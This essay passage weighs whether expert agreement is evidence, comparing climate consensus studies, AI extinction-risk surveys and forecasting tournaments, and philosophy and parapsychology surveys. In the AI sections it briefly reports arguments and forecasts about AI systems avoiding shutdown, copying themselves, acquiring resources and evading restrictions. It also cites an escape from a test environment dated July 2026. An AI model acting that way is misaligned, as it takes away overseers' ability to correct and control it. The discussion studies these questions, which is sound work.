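Lynas and colleagues prefer to count papers that take no position as accepting that humans are causing climate change. They think it very unlikely that researchers who doubted this would publish study after study on the effects of climate change without ever raising the question. They add that deciding whether an abstract "implies" a position is subjective, and that an explicit objection is easier to recognise.

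About 69% of the papers in the sample took no position. Whether they are left out or counted as acceptance changes the result by only 0.3 percentage points, because almost all the papers that do take a position agree.

### Agreement among specialists

Other studies asked climate scientists directly or classified them by what they had signed, and compared specialists with everyone else. For a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists, and 3,146 took part. When asked whether human activity was a "significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures, 82% said yes. The most specialised respondents named climate science as their field and had written more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change. Of the 77 who answered this question, 75 (97.4%) said yes.

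Those 77 people were only about 2% of the sample. Their result is consistent with true agreement in the group of anywhere from about 91% to nearly 100%. The gap between them and less specialised respondents is still too large to put down to chance. Only 48 of 103 economic geologists, who study deposits such as ores and fuels, said yes.

For a 2010 study, William Anderegg and colleagues collected the names of 1,372 people who had signed public statements about climate change or contributed to scientific assessments. Without using a questionnaire, they classified each person as convinced or unconvinced that humans had caused most of the recent warming. About 66% were convinced. They then ranked people by how many climate papers they had published, requiring at least 20 to count as an expert. Of the top 200, 97% to 98% were convinced. The list omitted anyone who had never taken a public position,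 much as Cook's 97% left out papers that took no position.

In 2016 Cook, Oreskes, Doran, Anderegg and others who had run such studies published a joint review. They concluded that agreement rises with expertise, and that 90% to 100% of publishing climate scientists agreed that humans are causing recent warming. The table compares those two studies with four later surveys from the review.

| People in the study | Agreement overall | Who counted as most expert | Size of expert group | Agreement among experts |
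|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth scientists | 82% | Climate scientists with over half their recent papers on climate change | 77 | 97% |
| Signers of statements and contributors to assessments | 66% | Those with the most climate papers | 200 | 97% to 98% |
| Members of the American Meteorological Society | 73% | Climate specialists who published mostly on climate | 124 | 93% |
| Climate researchers and signers of public statements | 84% | Those who reported more than 10 climate papers | 623 | 89% |
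| Members of a general US science association | 87% | Working Earth scientists with doctorates | 132 | 93% |
| Biological and physical scientists at US universities | 92% | Those who mainly researched climate change | 306 | 97% |

Agreement was higher among the specialists in all six studies, by anywhere from 5 points to more than 30. Comparing the last column across studies is harder because the questions differed. Among the meteorological society's climate specialists, 78% said recent warming was mostly human-caused, and another 10% said human and natural causes were equal. The survey team reached 93% by adding people who accepted some human contribution when asked a follow-up question. The 78% is the right figure for how many specialists thought humans were the main cause.

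The review was a response to Tol, who had argued that Cook's 97% was higher than most other estimates. According to Skeptical Science's *It's settled*, he used sub-samples from earlier surveys. His estimates ranged from 7% to 100%, and the reviewers objected that he had mixed experts with non-experts such as the economic geologists. The 7% was bound to be low because it came from a group selected from people unconvinced by human-caused warming.

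The reviewers were right to reject the 7%. The geologists belong in a report of what Earth scientists believe, but their opinions are weaker evidence about the atmosphere than those of people who study it. Powell, who thinks agreement is nearly unanimous, criticised the review from the opposite position. He noted that its range of 90% to 100% covered six studies by its own authors, while surveys by other researchers had found 83.5% and 88.5%.

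The climate scientist Judith Curry questions whether even the specialists had examined the evidence. In *The paradox of the climate change consensus* (2016), she writes that most respondents to such surveys have never published on what causes warming and rely instead on the existence of a consensus. This is a fair reason not to count each response as an independent judgment of the evidence. A climate scientist who models rainfall may understand the physics much better than a geologist does without having checked how much of the warming humans caused.

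Curry also endorses two other writers' stronger argument that near-unanimity on a question so hard to test is itself evidence against human-caused warming. But if funding and career pressure would make scientists agree whether or not the theory was true, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change an outsider's opinion. It would count against the theory only if scientists were more likely to agree when the theory was false, and Curry gives no good reason to think they are.

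In climate science, as in AI, selection as well as learning could explain why agreement rises with expertise. But outsiders can compare the climate specialists' claim with measurements instead of relying on the pattern of opinion. Even Curry accepts that temperatures have risen since 1880, that humans are adding carbon dioxide to the air and that the gas absorbs infrared radiation. Spencer and his fellow sceptic John Christy maintain one of the satellite temperature records that other scientists use to track the warming. If belief in global warming had shaped all the data, the two sceptics' record should look very different from the others.

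### Whether the method works for AI

A paper that takes no position is evidence of agreement only if the field has settled the question, so that supporters no longer bother to restate the answer, and if authors who disagree are likely to say so. Climate papers meet the first condition well and the second imperfectly, but machine learning papers meet neither.

Survey answers and public disputes show that machine-learning researchers haven't settled the question of extinction. Cook and colleagues cite a study of citations by Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman, who describe scientific agreement as beginning with intense argument, followed by rapid settlement and a move to new questions. If machine learning had followed that course, older papers would contain a long dispute about extinction, and later ones would take the answer for granted. Most machine-learning papers probably take no position on extinction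 because the question never came up.

Authors also wouldn't usually mention their doubts. A paper on how warming affects fisheries depends on the claim that the climate is changing, so its author has some reason to discuss the cause. But a paper on compressing images or speeding up training doesn't depend on any claim about extinction, so worried and unworried authors would write nearly the same paper. If 97% of papers by worried researchers and 99% of those by unworried researchers never mentioned extinction, the likelihood ratio for a paper that didn't mention it would be 0.98, which is almost no evidence of its author's view.

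Powell's rule can produce opposite conclusions from the same AI papers. In the earlier imaginary collection of 1,000 papers, 40 affirmed an extinction risk, 10 denied it and the other 950 took no position. If those 950 are counted as accepting the risk, 99% of the papers accept it, but if they are counted as denying it, 96% deny it. In climate science, outside evidence shows which view the silent authors probably hold, but anyone counting AI papers would need to establish this first.

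Leaving out the silent papers avoids that contradiction, but Tol's selection problem would be worse in AI than in climate science. People who work on keeping advanced AI under control mostly do so because they think it could be dangerous. Their closest counterparts in climate research study how to cut emissions, and almost all of their papers endorse human-caused warming. Sceptics about AI risk also have less to publish. A physicist who doubts human-caused warming can test whether cosmic rays affect clouds, but a researcher who thinks extinction is far-fetched may see nothing to test, and so write about something else.

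A useful count would start with papers that discuss the long-term dangers of AI, rather than all papers on machine learning. The search would need terms that sceptics use, such as "hype" or "normal technology", as well as "existential risk", or it would miss dissent as Cook's search did. Raters would have to separate papers that say AI systems can pursue the wrong goals from papers that say this could end humanity, since an author can accept the first claim and reject the second. They should count authors as well as papers, so that a researcher with 22 papers isn't counted as 22 people. Language models could read the full text of every paper, which would have taken Cook's volunteers far too long, though people would still need to check a sample of the ratings.

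The survey should then ask the researchers who wrote a random sample of silent papers what they believe and how much they have studied the subject. In the climate study, asking authors about their papers moved more than half of the silent abstracts into the endorsing group. That result doesn't show that AI researchers' answers would shift the count in the same direction, or that most of them have a view.

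Even a large majority among AI risk specialists would be weaker evidence than the majority among climate scientists. AI specialists can test parts of their argument, such as whether training produces unintended goals or whether a system evades its restrictions. But they have nothing comparable to the temperature record to test the step from those failures to human extinction, so outsiders have fewer ways to check whether the specialists agree because of the evidence or because of who chose to enter the field. The difference in opinion between specialists and others is also much smaller in AI. Among the Earth scientists Doran and Zimmerman surveyed, agreement rose from 82% overall to 97% among the specialists, while the AI researchers who had thought most about the subject gave a median risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

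## Studies that make people engage and then ask again

Surveys and paper counts record opinions at one moment, so they can't show whether specialists came to worry because of what they read. Some researchers have asked people to estimate AI risk, had them read or argue about it, and then asked again. The most intensive of these studies used people who already knew the arguments, while the studies that included newcomers gave them about an hour.

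### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, and some of the figures from Karger and colleagues given earlier come from it. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. About half were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events a few months or years ahead, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

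Experts and superforecasters made forecasts alone, then discussed them online within their own group, and later argued with the other group. AI experts ended with a median forecast of a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters with 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. The organisers also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

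Critics doubted that the participants had really engaged. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), but 40 hours spread evenly over its 59 questions is about 40 minutes each. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the "AI experts", had hardly encountered the case for extinction risk from AI before. Peter McCluskey, a participant on the worried side, had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain to anyone else why AI wasn't mostly hype.

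### How the forecasters have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

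This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to distrust their 0.38% forecast, because an error of ten years matters much less to a forecast that runs to 2100 than to one that runs to 2030. A person can also expect very capable AI soon and still think people will control it.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its first results appeared in November 2025 and included the misworded 23% discussed earlier. Panellists don't have to study the subject before giving their opinions, but the results show where the experts stand after four years of rapid progress. In May and June 2026, panellists answered questions for the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The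 median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

Even that 10% is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, so it gives no sign that faster progress has made experts much more worried about catastrophes on this scale. It doesn't show that they have become less worried either, because different people answered and the 2022 question didn't specify a speed of progress.

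Superforecasters think some dangers from AI are likely. Their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

### Eighty hours with the other side

The Institute answered the tournament's critics with a smaller study that covered only AI risk. It adapted adversarial collaboration, a method in which researchers with clashing theories design tests of their predictions together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes the method as a way to break deadlocked debates. In the study, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk spent April and May 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

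The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Most of the concerned group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the study and much other work on AI risk, had suggested many of them. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each summarised the other's views. They also debated on an online forum.

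| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| People who raised their estimate | 5, plus 1 who corrected a typo | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

These are estimates of the chance that by 2100 AI will cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This outcome is narrower than the one Grace and colleagues asked about, since humanity could permanently lose power without going extinct or collapsing. The sceptics' 0.12% therefore can't be compared directly with the survey's 5%. For the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were higher, at 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group.

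The arguments changed people's estimates even less than the table suggests. Three of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to the newly released GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument from the debate, namely a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

The sceptics' lack of movement is striking because most of the extra material came from the concerned side. Before the study, they read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this century may be the most important in history, and other resources that the foundation's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. If they had been sceptical because they lacked good explanations, the reading and the sessions should have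 made them less so.

By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues call the study "moderate evidence" in one place, and "strong evidence" in another, that a lack of engagement doesn't explain the disagreement. "Moderate" is the better description, because the study had only 22 people and the sceptics qualified by staying below 1% in the tournament, which excluded anyone persuaded by its four months of argument. The result shows that informed sceptics can stay sceptical, but not how many AI researchers who have never studied the question would stay sceptical if they did.

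### What they still disagreed about

The two groups agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned person gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

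The two groups also reasoned differently about unfamiliar events. The sceptics tended to think many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group tended to think many things must go right for it to survive. Suppose four independent safeguards each have an 80% chance of working. If a disaster requires all four to fail, its probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. If a single failure is enough, the probability is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 59%. Two people who agree about every safeguard can therefore give answers as far apart as the two groups did.

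The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus, had followed the argument that systems with different goals would all seek power, but he had discussed enough thought experiments at college to treat such arguments with "a high degree of skepticism". His opinion is a considered one, and more reading of the same kind would be unlikely to change it.

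Demonstrations might change people's estimates. One of the most informative questions the groups found was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned person 25%. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The OpenAI breakout of July 2026 was roughly the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted, though the question requires more than escaping from a test environment. The Institute could learn a good deal by asking the same 11 people for new estimates now.

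Each group also gave more weight to the opinions of people like themselves. The most informative event for the sceptics would be other superforecasters becoming worried. For the concerned group, one of the most informative would be at least three of five named AI safety researchers halving their estimates by 2030, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their own estimate at all if that happened. A peer's change of mind can be a sign of new evidence, so relying on peers isn't necessarily copying them, but it makes the 11 estimates in each group less independent.

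Some answers were unstable even among these participants. They considered a scenario in which AI systems kill large and growing numbers of people by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, members of the concerned group treated this as one of the most alarming things that could happen. After about an hour, the median participant instead said the scenario would lower their estimate of existential catastrophe, from 28.4% to 17%. If specialists can reverse an answer after an hour's thought, a researcher's first answer to an unfamiliar survey question deserves little confidence.

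### Gates's interviews with AI researchers

None of these studies started with ordinary AI researchers. Vael Gates, who works to get researchers interested in AI safety, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences and found the other five through recommendations. People could decline, so those who took part may have been more open to the subject than their colleagues.

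Of the 97 researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety in some sense, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented two arguments and asked the researchers what they thought. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

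The researchers were split on both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the one about designers' intentions, 55 said at some point in the conversation that it was valid and 58 said at some point that it was invalid, so at least 18 people gave both answers. A questionnaire would have recorded only one answer from each of them, and which one might have depended on when they filled it in.

People new to alignment accepted the argument almost as often as those who had heard of it. Thirty of the roughly 57 newcomers called it valid (53%), compared with about 25 of the other 40 (63%), and chance could easily produce a gap of that size in such small groups. So about half of these researchers accepted an important step in the case for concern once somebody explained it, though accepting that step is much less than accepting that AI could cause extinction. The other half's objections were mostly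 about the substance of the argument. Some expected developers to catch the faults in testing, and others thought ordinary progress in AI would solve the problem.

Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees five or six months later, and 82 replied. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are high figures for a single conversation. But a researcher who became surer that the argument was wrong could also have reported a lasting effect, and some may have wanted to be kind to an interviewer they had liked.

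Changes of opinion during the interviews are easier to interpret. Thirty people said at some point that machines with a person's general abilities would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when such machines would arrive. Gates checked four of the nine, and all four had said "never" first. An hour's discussion can evidently unsettle an opinion that a survey would have recorded as firm.

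Gates also asked 58 interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. The true share is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later, so the change was probably real for some of them. But no comparable group spent an hour with a well-prepared sceptic, so the interviews can't show whether the arguments persuaded people or whether any friendly expert could have done so.

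### An evening at Harvard

In a newer experiment, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 to measure which way their views changed. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Audience questions took about another 13 minutes.

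Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The midpoint of the median range rose from 50% to 70%, and the average estimate from about 51% to 57%.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
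|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people at every level of familiarity gave similar estimates. The newcomers' estimates then rose, which is consistent with a learning effect, and tended to end up higher than those of the more familiar people.

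That last result complicates the idea that more study means more worry. If the talk had only taught newcomers what experts already knew, the newcomers' estimates should have moved towards the experts' estimates, but they moved past them. Newcomers may have heard a strong case for alarm before they had time to think of objections. The experts may also have differed from the newcomers from the start. The fall in the experts' average came from only two people.

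Other features of the evening probably exaggerated the change. The speaker co-wrote the study and was promoting the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the results leave out their reaction. The audience was also unusual, with a starting estimate ten times the median among AI researchers.

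Field's short texts, by contrast, hardly changed the views of the AI experts who read them. An hour with a persuasive speaker may change more minds than five minutes of reading, but AI experts may also be harder to persuade than people who chose to attend such a talk.

### People who changed their minds

Individual accounts can show what changed someone's mind, which the averages can't. Yoshua Bengio has said he knew of the arguments for years but didn't take them seriously because he thought human-level AI was far off. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023 he gave a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

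New evidence about the technology seems to have moved Bengio more than any new argument. That makes his change of mind more informative to an outsider, since he would presumably have stayed calm if the systems had stayed weak. It also shows that people can hear an argument many times without really considering it. A survey in 2020 might have recorded him as familiar with AI risk and unworried, which would have made him look like an informed sceptic.

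Ben Garfinkel moved in the other direction when he re-examined the classic arguments for AI catastrophe as a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. In a 2020 interview he said he now found them weaker than he once had, partly because they tended to assume a sudden leap in ability. He still thought the risk deserved work. His survey answers might have looked much like those of someone who had always been a little worried.

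People who have argued about the subject for years can also still disagree almost completely. Field writes that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. At least one of them must be badly wrong, despite knowing the arguments well.

### Would the unengaged agree if they studied the question?

Worried specialists sometimes claim that their colleagues would agree with them if they thought about it. A modest version of this claim has some support, because a fair number of newcomers accept an important part of the arguments when somebody explains them, and some become more worried. There is much less support for the stronger claim that most researchers would end up about as worried as the specialists, because 80 hours of study barely changed the views of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration.

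By a rough calculation, the two versions are far apart. At Harvard, the average estimate among people with a little familiarity rose 12 points from around 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. If studying the arguments changed an AI researcher's odds by the same factor, an estimate of 5% would rise to about 8%. Reaching the concerned group's 20% would require multiplying the odds by almost five. The 8% is only an illustration, because Kestin and Soares' audience wasn't typical and a longer course might do more. But it is close to the 9% median among researchers in the 2023 survey who had thought a lot about the subject.

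Researchers who accept the stronger claim about themselves should change their number before doing the reading. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. By the same rule, a researcher at 5% can give at most a 25% chance that study would bring them to 20% or more. Surveyors could ask respondents what they would expect to believe after 40 hours of reading on both sides. Answering 5% now and 20% later would show that the 5% wasn't a settled opinion.

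None of these studies gave randomly chosen AI researchers many hours with the best material from both sides and compared them with a group that studied something else. Until one does, the claim sceptics sometimes make, that worried people would calm down if they spent time with thoughtful critics, is just as uncertain. The concerned group spent a median of 31 hours on a project built around such critics, and its median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Half of those who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public.

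## Other fields in which specialists differ from their colleagues

No experiment on AI researchers has yet run long enough to separate the effects of learning from those of selection. But specialists in other subjects also disagree with their colleagues, and some have reported in surveys what they believed before they specialized. The best-documented cases come from philosophy.

*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports on a late-2009 survey in which 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments answered 30 questions and named their specialities. Among those who took a side, specialists and non-specialists differed by about nine percentage points on average. According to a post on PhilPapers, the online philosophy index that ran the survey, the gap was by far the largest on the question about God. The second largest was on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice.

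### Belief in God among philosophers of religion

In 2009, 14.6% of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards theism, and 72.8% atheism. Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 and found 18.9% and 66.9% (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). The new survey covered many more departments, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that philosophers had become more religious. In both surveys, philosophers of religion gave very different answers from their colleagues. The philosopher Helen De Cruz found similar gaps in two surveys of her own, one of them with Johan De Smedt.

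| Survey | Theists among philosophers of religion | Theists among other philosophers | Philosophers of religion surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, 2009 | 72% | 12% | 47 |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, published 2016 | 73% | 24% | 271 |
| De Cruz, 2017 | 61% | 15% | 119 |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | 70% | about 15% | 141 |

*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay by a convert to theism, gives the 2020 figure for specialists. Subtracting them from the total leaves about 15% among everyone else.

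Skeptic Ink's *80 of specialists believe in god* (2013) offers two explanations for the gap. People who study the subject may discover good reasons to believe, or believers may choose to study it. The blogger strongly suspected the second. The convert partly agrees, but adds that selection may also have shaped the secular majority. If philosophy has a reputation for hostility to religion, devout students may avoid it, so the other philosophers aren't a neutral sample either.

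De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion why they had entered the field and whether their beliefs had changed. Of the 139 replies she analysed, 44% gave religious upbringing or identity as a reason for entering. Seventeen people had gone from religious belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates, and 13 had gone the other way.

Her figures show roughly what views today's theists, atheists and agnostics started with, assuming that everyone who reported no such change started with the view they hold now.

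| | Now theist | Now atheist or agnostic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began as believers | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Began as non-believers | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 33 | 118 |

By this calculation, 73% of the group started as believers and 72% are believers now. Changes of mind therefore did not raise the share of theists among the specialists, and selection could explain the whole gap between them and other philosophers.

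But a stable total can hide a learning effect. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, objects that the conversion counts should be adjusted for how many respondents began as theists. Of the 86 who did, 14% lost their belief, while 34% of the 32 who began as non-believers became believers. If typical philosophers, 15% of them theists, studied the subject and changed their minds at those rates, about 42% would end up as theists. Learning would then explain nearly half of the gap between 15% and 72%, and selection the rest.

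The true share is probably higher than that. The 34% rests on 11 people, some of whom may have converted first and taken up the subject because of it. Atheists who choose to study religion may also be more open to it than atheists who study logic. De Cruz could question only people still in the field. If some atheists left because they found the arguments poor, or some believers left because they lost their faith, her figures exaggerate how far study leads people towards theism. Selection therefore seems to explain most of the gap and may explain all of it.

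### Bias after entry

Selection explains who enters a field, but people can also reason badly once they are in it. Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols argued in *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion* (2013) that the field is too partisan and too narrow, largely because of cognitive bias and group influence. A believer who finds a flaw in an argument for God may try to repair the argument, but accept a flaw in an argument for atheism at once. If most colleagues share the belief, few will point out the double standard.

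De Cruz thinks critics exaggerate the problem of prejudice, because only 18% of her respondents reported little or no change in their beliefs. That figure is weak reassurance, since another 17% said their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated, which someone would also say after years of collecting arguments for a conclusion they never doubted. Twenty respondents put their religious beliefs ahead of their philosophy. One wrote that he would "redo my sums" if philosophy contradicted the plain reading of Scripture. His belief in God is almost no evidence about the arguments, since he would hold it however they turned out.

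Specialising seems to affect how people judge arguments. De Cruz found that theists gave higher ratings to arguments for God and atheists to arguments against, and she at first attributed this mainly to confirmation bias. After a more detailed analysis, which First Things' *Arguments for Believers* quotes, she concluded that specialising also affected how people rated many of the arguments. But specialists may have judged those arguments differently even before they specialised.

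An outsider can therefore learn little from the size of the specialists' majority, though none of this shows that they are wrong about God. The arguments that persuaded the 23 people who changed sides would be more informative, although about as many people moved in one direction as in the other.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor can no longer change what is in the boxes.

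If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. That seems a good reason to take only the closed box. But your choice can't affect what is already in it, and whatever is there, taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more. Philosophers who think a choice should depend only on what it can cause therefore take both.

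| Group | Take both | Take one | Take both, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers, 2009 | 31% | 21% | 60% |
| 31 decision theorists, 2009 | 61% | 26% | 70% |
| All philosophers, 2020 | 39% | 31% | 56% |
| 48 decision theorists, 2020 | 73% | 21% | 78% |

Most of the 2009 gap between 61% and 31% arose because nearly half of all philosophers took no side. Among those who did, the gap was about ten points, which could be due to chance because only 27 of the decision theorists had chosen a side. The 2020 gap of 22 points is harder to explain by chance. That survey left out the 40% of philosophers who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

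Specialists are sometimes less willing than their colleagues to take sides, possibly because studying a question can lead someone to conclude that it is badly posed. Across all 30 questions in their 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers found that specialists rejected the choice between the main answers 15.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% for non-specialists.

Prior commitment is a much less likely explanation here than in philosophy of religion. People aren't raised to favour taking both boxes, and most first meet the puzzle in a class or a book. Undergraduates in the 2009 survey leaned slightly towards one box, by 40 to 35, while philosophy faculty leaned towards two. Training may therefore change minds, although students who take both boxes might also be more likely to stay in philosophy. Decision theory could attract people who already liked the reasoning for taking both boxes, but probably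 few of them chose the career to defend it.

Even if specialists differ because of what they learned, their opinions can be a poor guide to the truth. De Cruz recounts the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most Oxford graduate students of his generation thought some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean, while most at Harvard didn't. Both groups had studied the question, but they seem to have learned their answers from their departments. Decision theorists may likewise pass on a preference for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem along with the arguments for it.

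Experiments can't settle the matter either. Both sides agree that people who take one box would leave richer, but those who take both reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational choices. The specialists' majority view has no outside check, but it is better evidence than the majority view among philosophers of religion, because more of the people who hold it probably reached it by studying the problem.

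### Parapsychology

Parapsychologists study claimed abilities such as extrasensory perception (ESP), which means gaining information without the known senses. Most think there is something real to find. The sociologist James McClenon surveyed leading members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science for a paper published in 1982, and only about 29% called ESP an established fact or a likely possibility.

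Psychologists have been more doubtful about extrasensory perception (ESP) than other academics. In 1979 Mahlon Wagner and Mary Monnet reported on a survey of more than 1,000 American college professors. Of the natural scientists, 55% called ESP an established fact or a likely possibility, compared with 34% of psychologists. Another 34% of psychologists called ESP impossible, an answer that only 2% of the other professors gave.

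Few of these psychologists can have studied parapsychology closely, but they knew how easily an experimenter can give away an answer without meaning to, or report only the tests that worked. Outsiders who discount parapsychologists rely partly on this knowledge from a neighbouring field and partly on physics, which offers no known way for ESP to work. They also point to cases of fraud and to results that other laboratories can't reproduce.

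In 1995 two experts reviewed the American government's research on "remote viewing", the supposed ability to describe distant places by ESP. The statistician Jessica Utts concluded that the experiments had established a real effect. The psychologist Ray Hyman agreed that chance couldn't explain the results, but he wanted independent laboratories to repeat the most recent experiments before he accepted her conclusion. He couldn't identify a flaw in those experiments, but his doubt was a considered opinion because he had studied the evidence.

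His caution looks reasonable given a later result. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students correctly guessed which of two curtains would hide an erotic picture 53.1% of the time, although a computer chose the curtain only after they had guessed. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues planned a much larger version with the help of both believers and sceptics, and published it in 2023. In about 38,000 guesses, people were right 49.9% of the time.

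### What separates the cases

Four features affect how much an outsider should learn from a specialist majority.

| | Philosophy of religion | Newcomb's problem | Parapsychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does belief motivate entry? | Often | Probably seldom | Often |
| Do doubters leave? | Unknown, though some stay | They have little reason to | Some do |
| Could a test prove the specialists wrong? | Hardly | No | Yes, on particular claims |
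| Do jobs depend on the answer? | Some do, since 30% of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions | No | Largely |

Susan Blackmore's career shows why it matters whether doubters leave a field. She took up parapsychology after a vivid out-of-body experience as a student, spent years looking for ESP without finding any sign of it, became a sceptic and eventually gave up the research. A survey of working parapsychologists would no longer include her, although she had tested the claims more thoroughly than most people who believe them.

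People may join a field because they believe its claims, or leave because they doubt them, and the claims can still be true. Outsiders can check the claims of climate science directly, but in fields where they can't, they have to pay more attention to who joined and who left.

### Where AI risk research belongs

Many people who work on AI safety entered the field because they were already worried about AI. Some came through effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to choose careers in which they can do the most good, and whose advisers have long recommended work on extinction risks. Their belief in the danger led them to study it, much as faith led many of De Cruz's respondents to their field.

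Others started in ordinary AI research. Stuart Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook long before he became known for his warnings, and Geoffrey Hinton spent decades improving neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. He only later concluded that it would probably be disastrous.

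Safety researchers who came from ordinary machine learning may still have been selected for worry. An engineer who worried about extinction for years before moving to a safety team was selected just as much as a philosophy student who did the same. Selection depends on what people thought before they studied the arguments. Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio were once unworried, but a few famous cases can't show how common such changes of mind are. Someone should put De Cruz's questions to a few hundred safety researchers and to people who have left the field.

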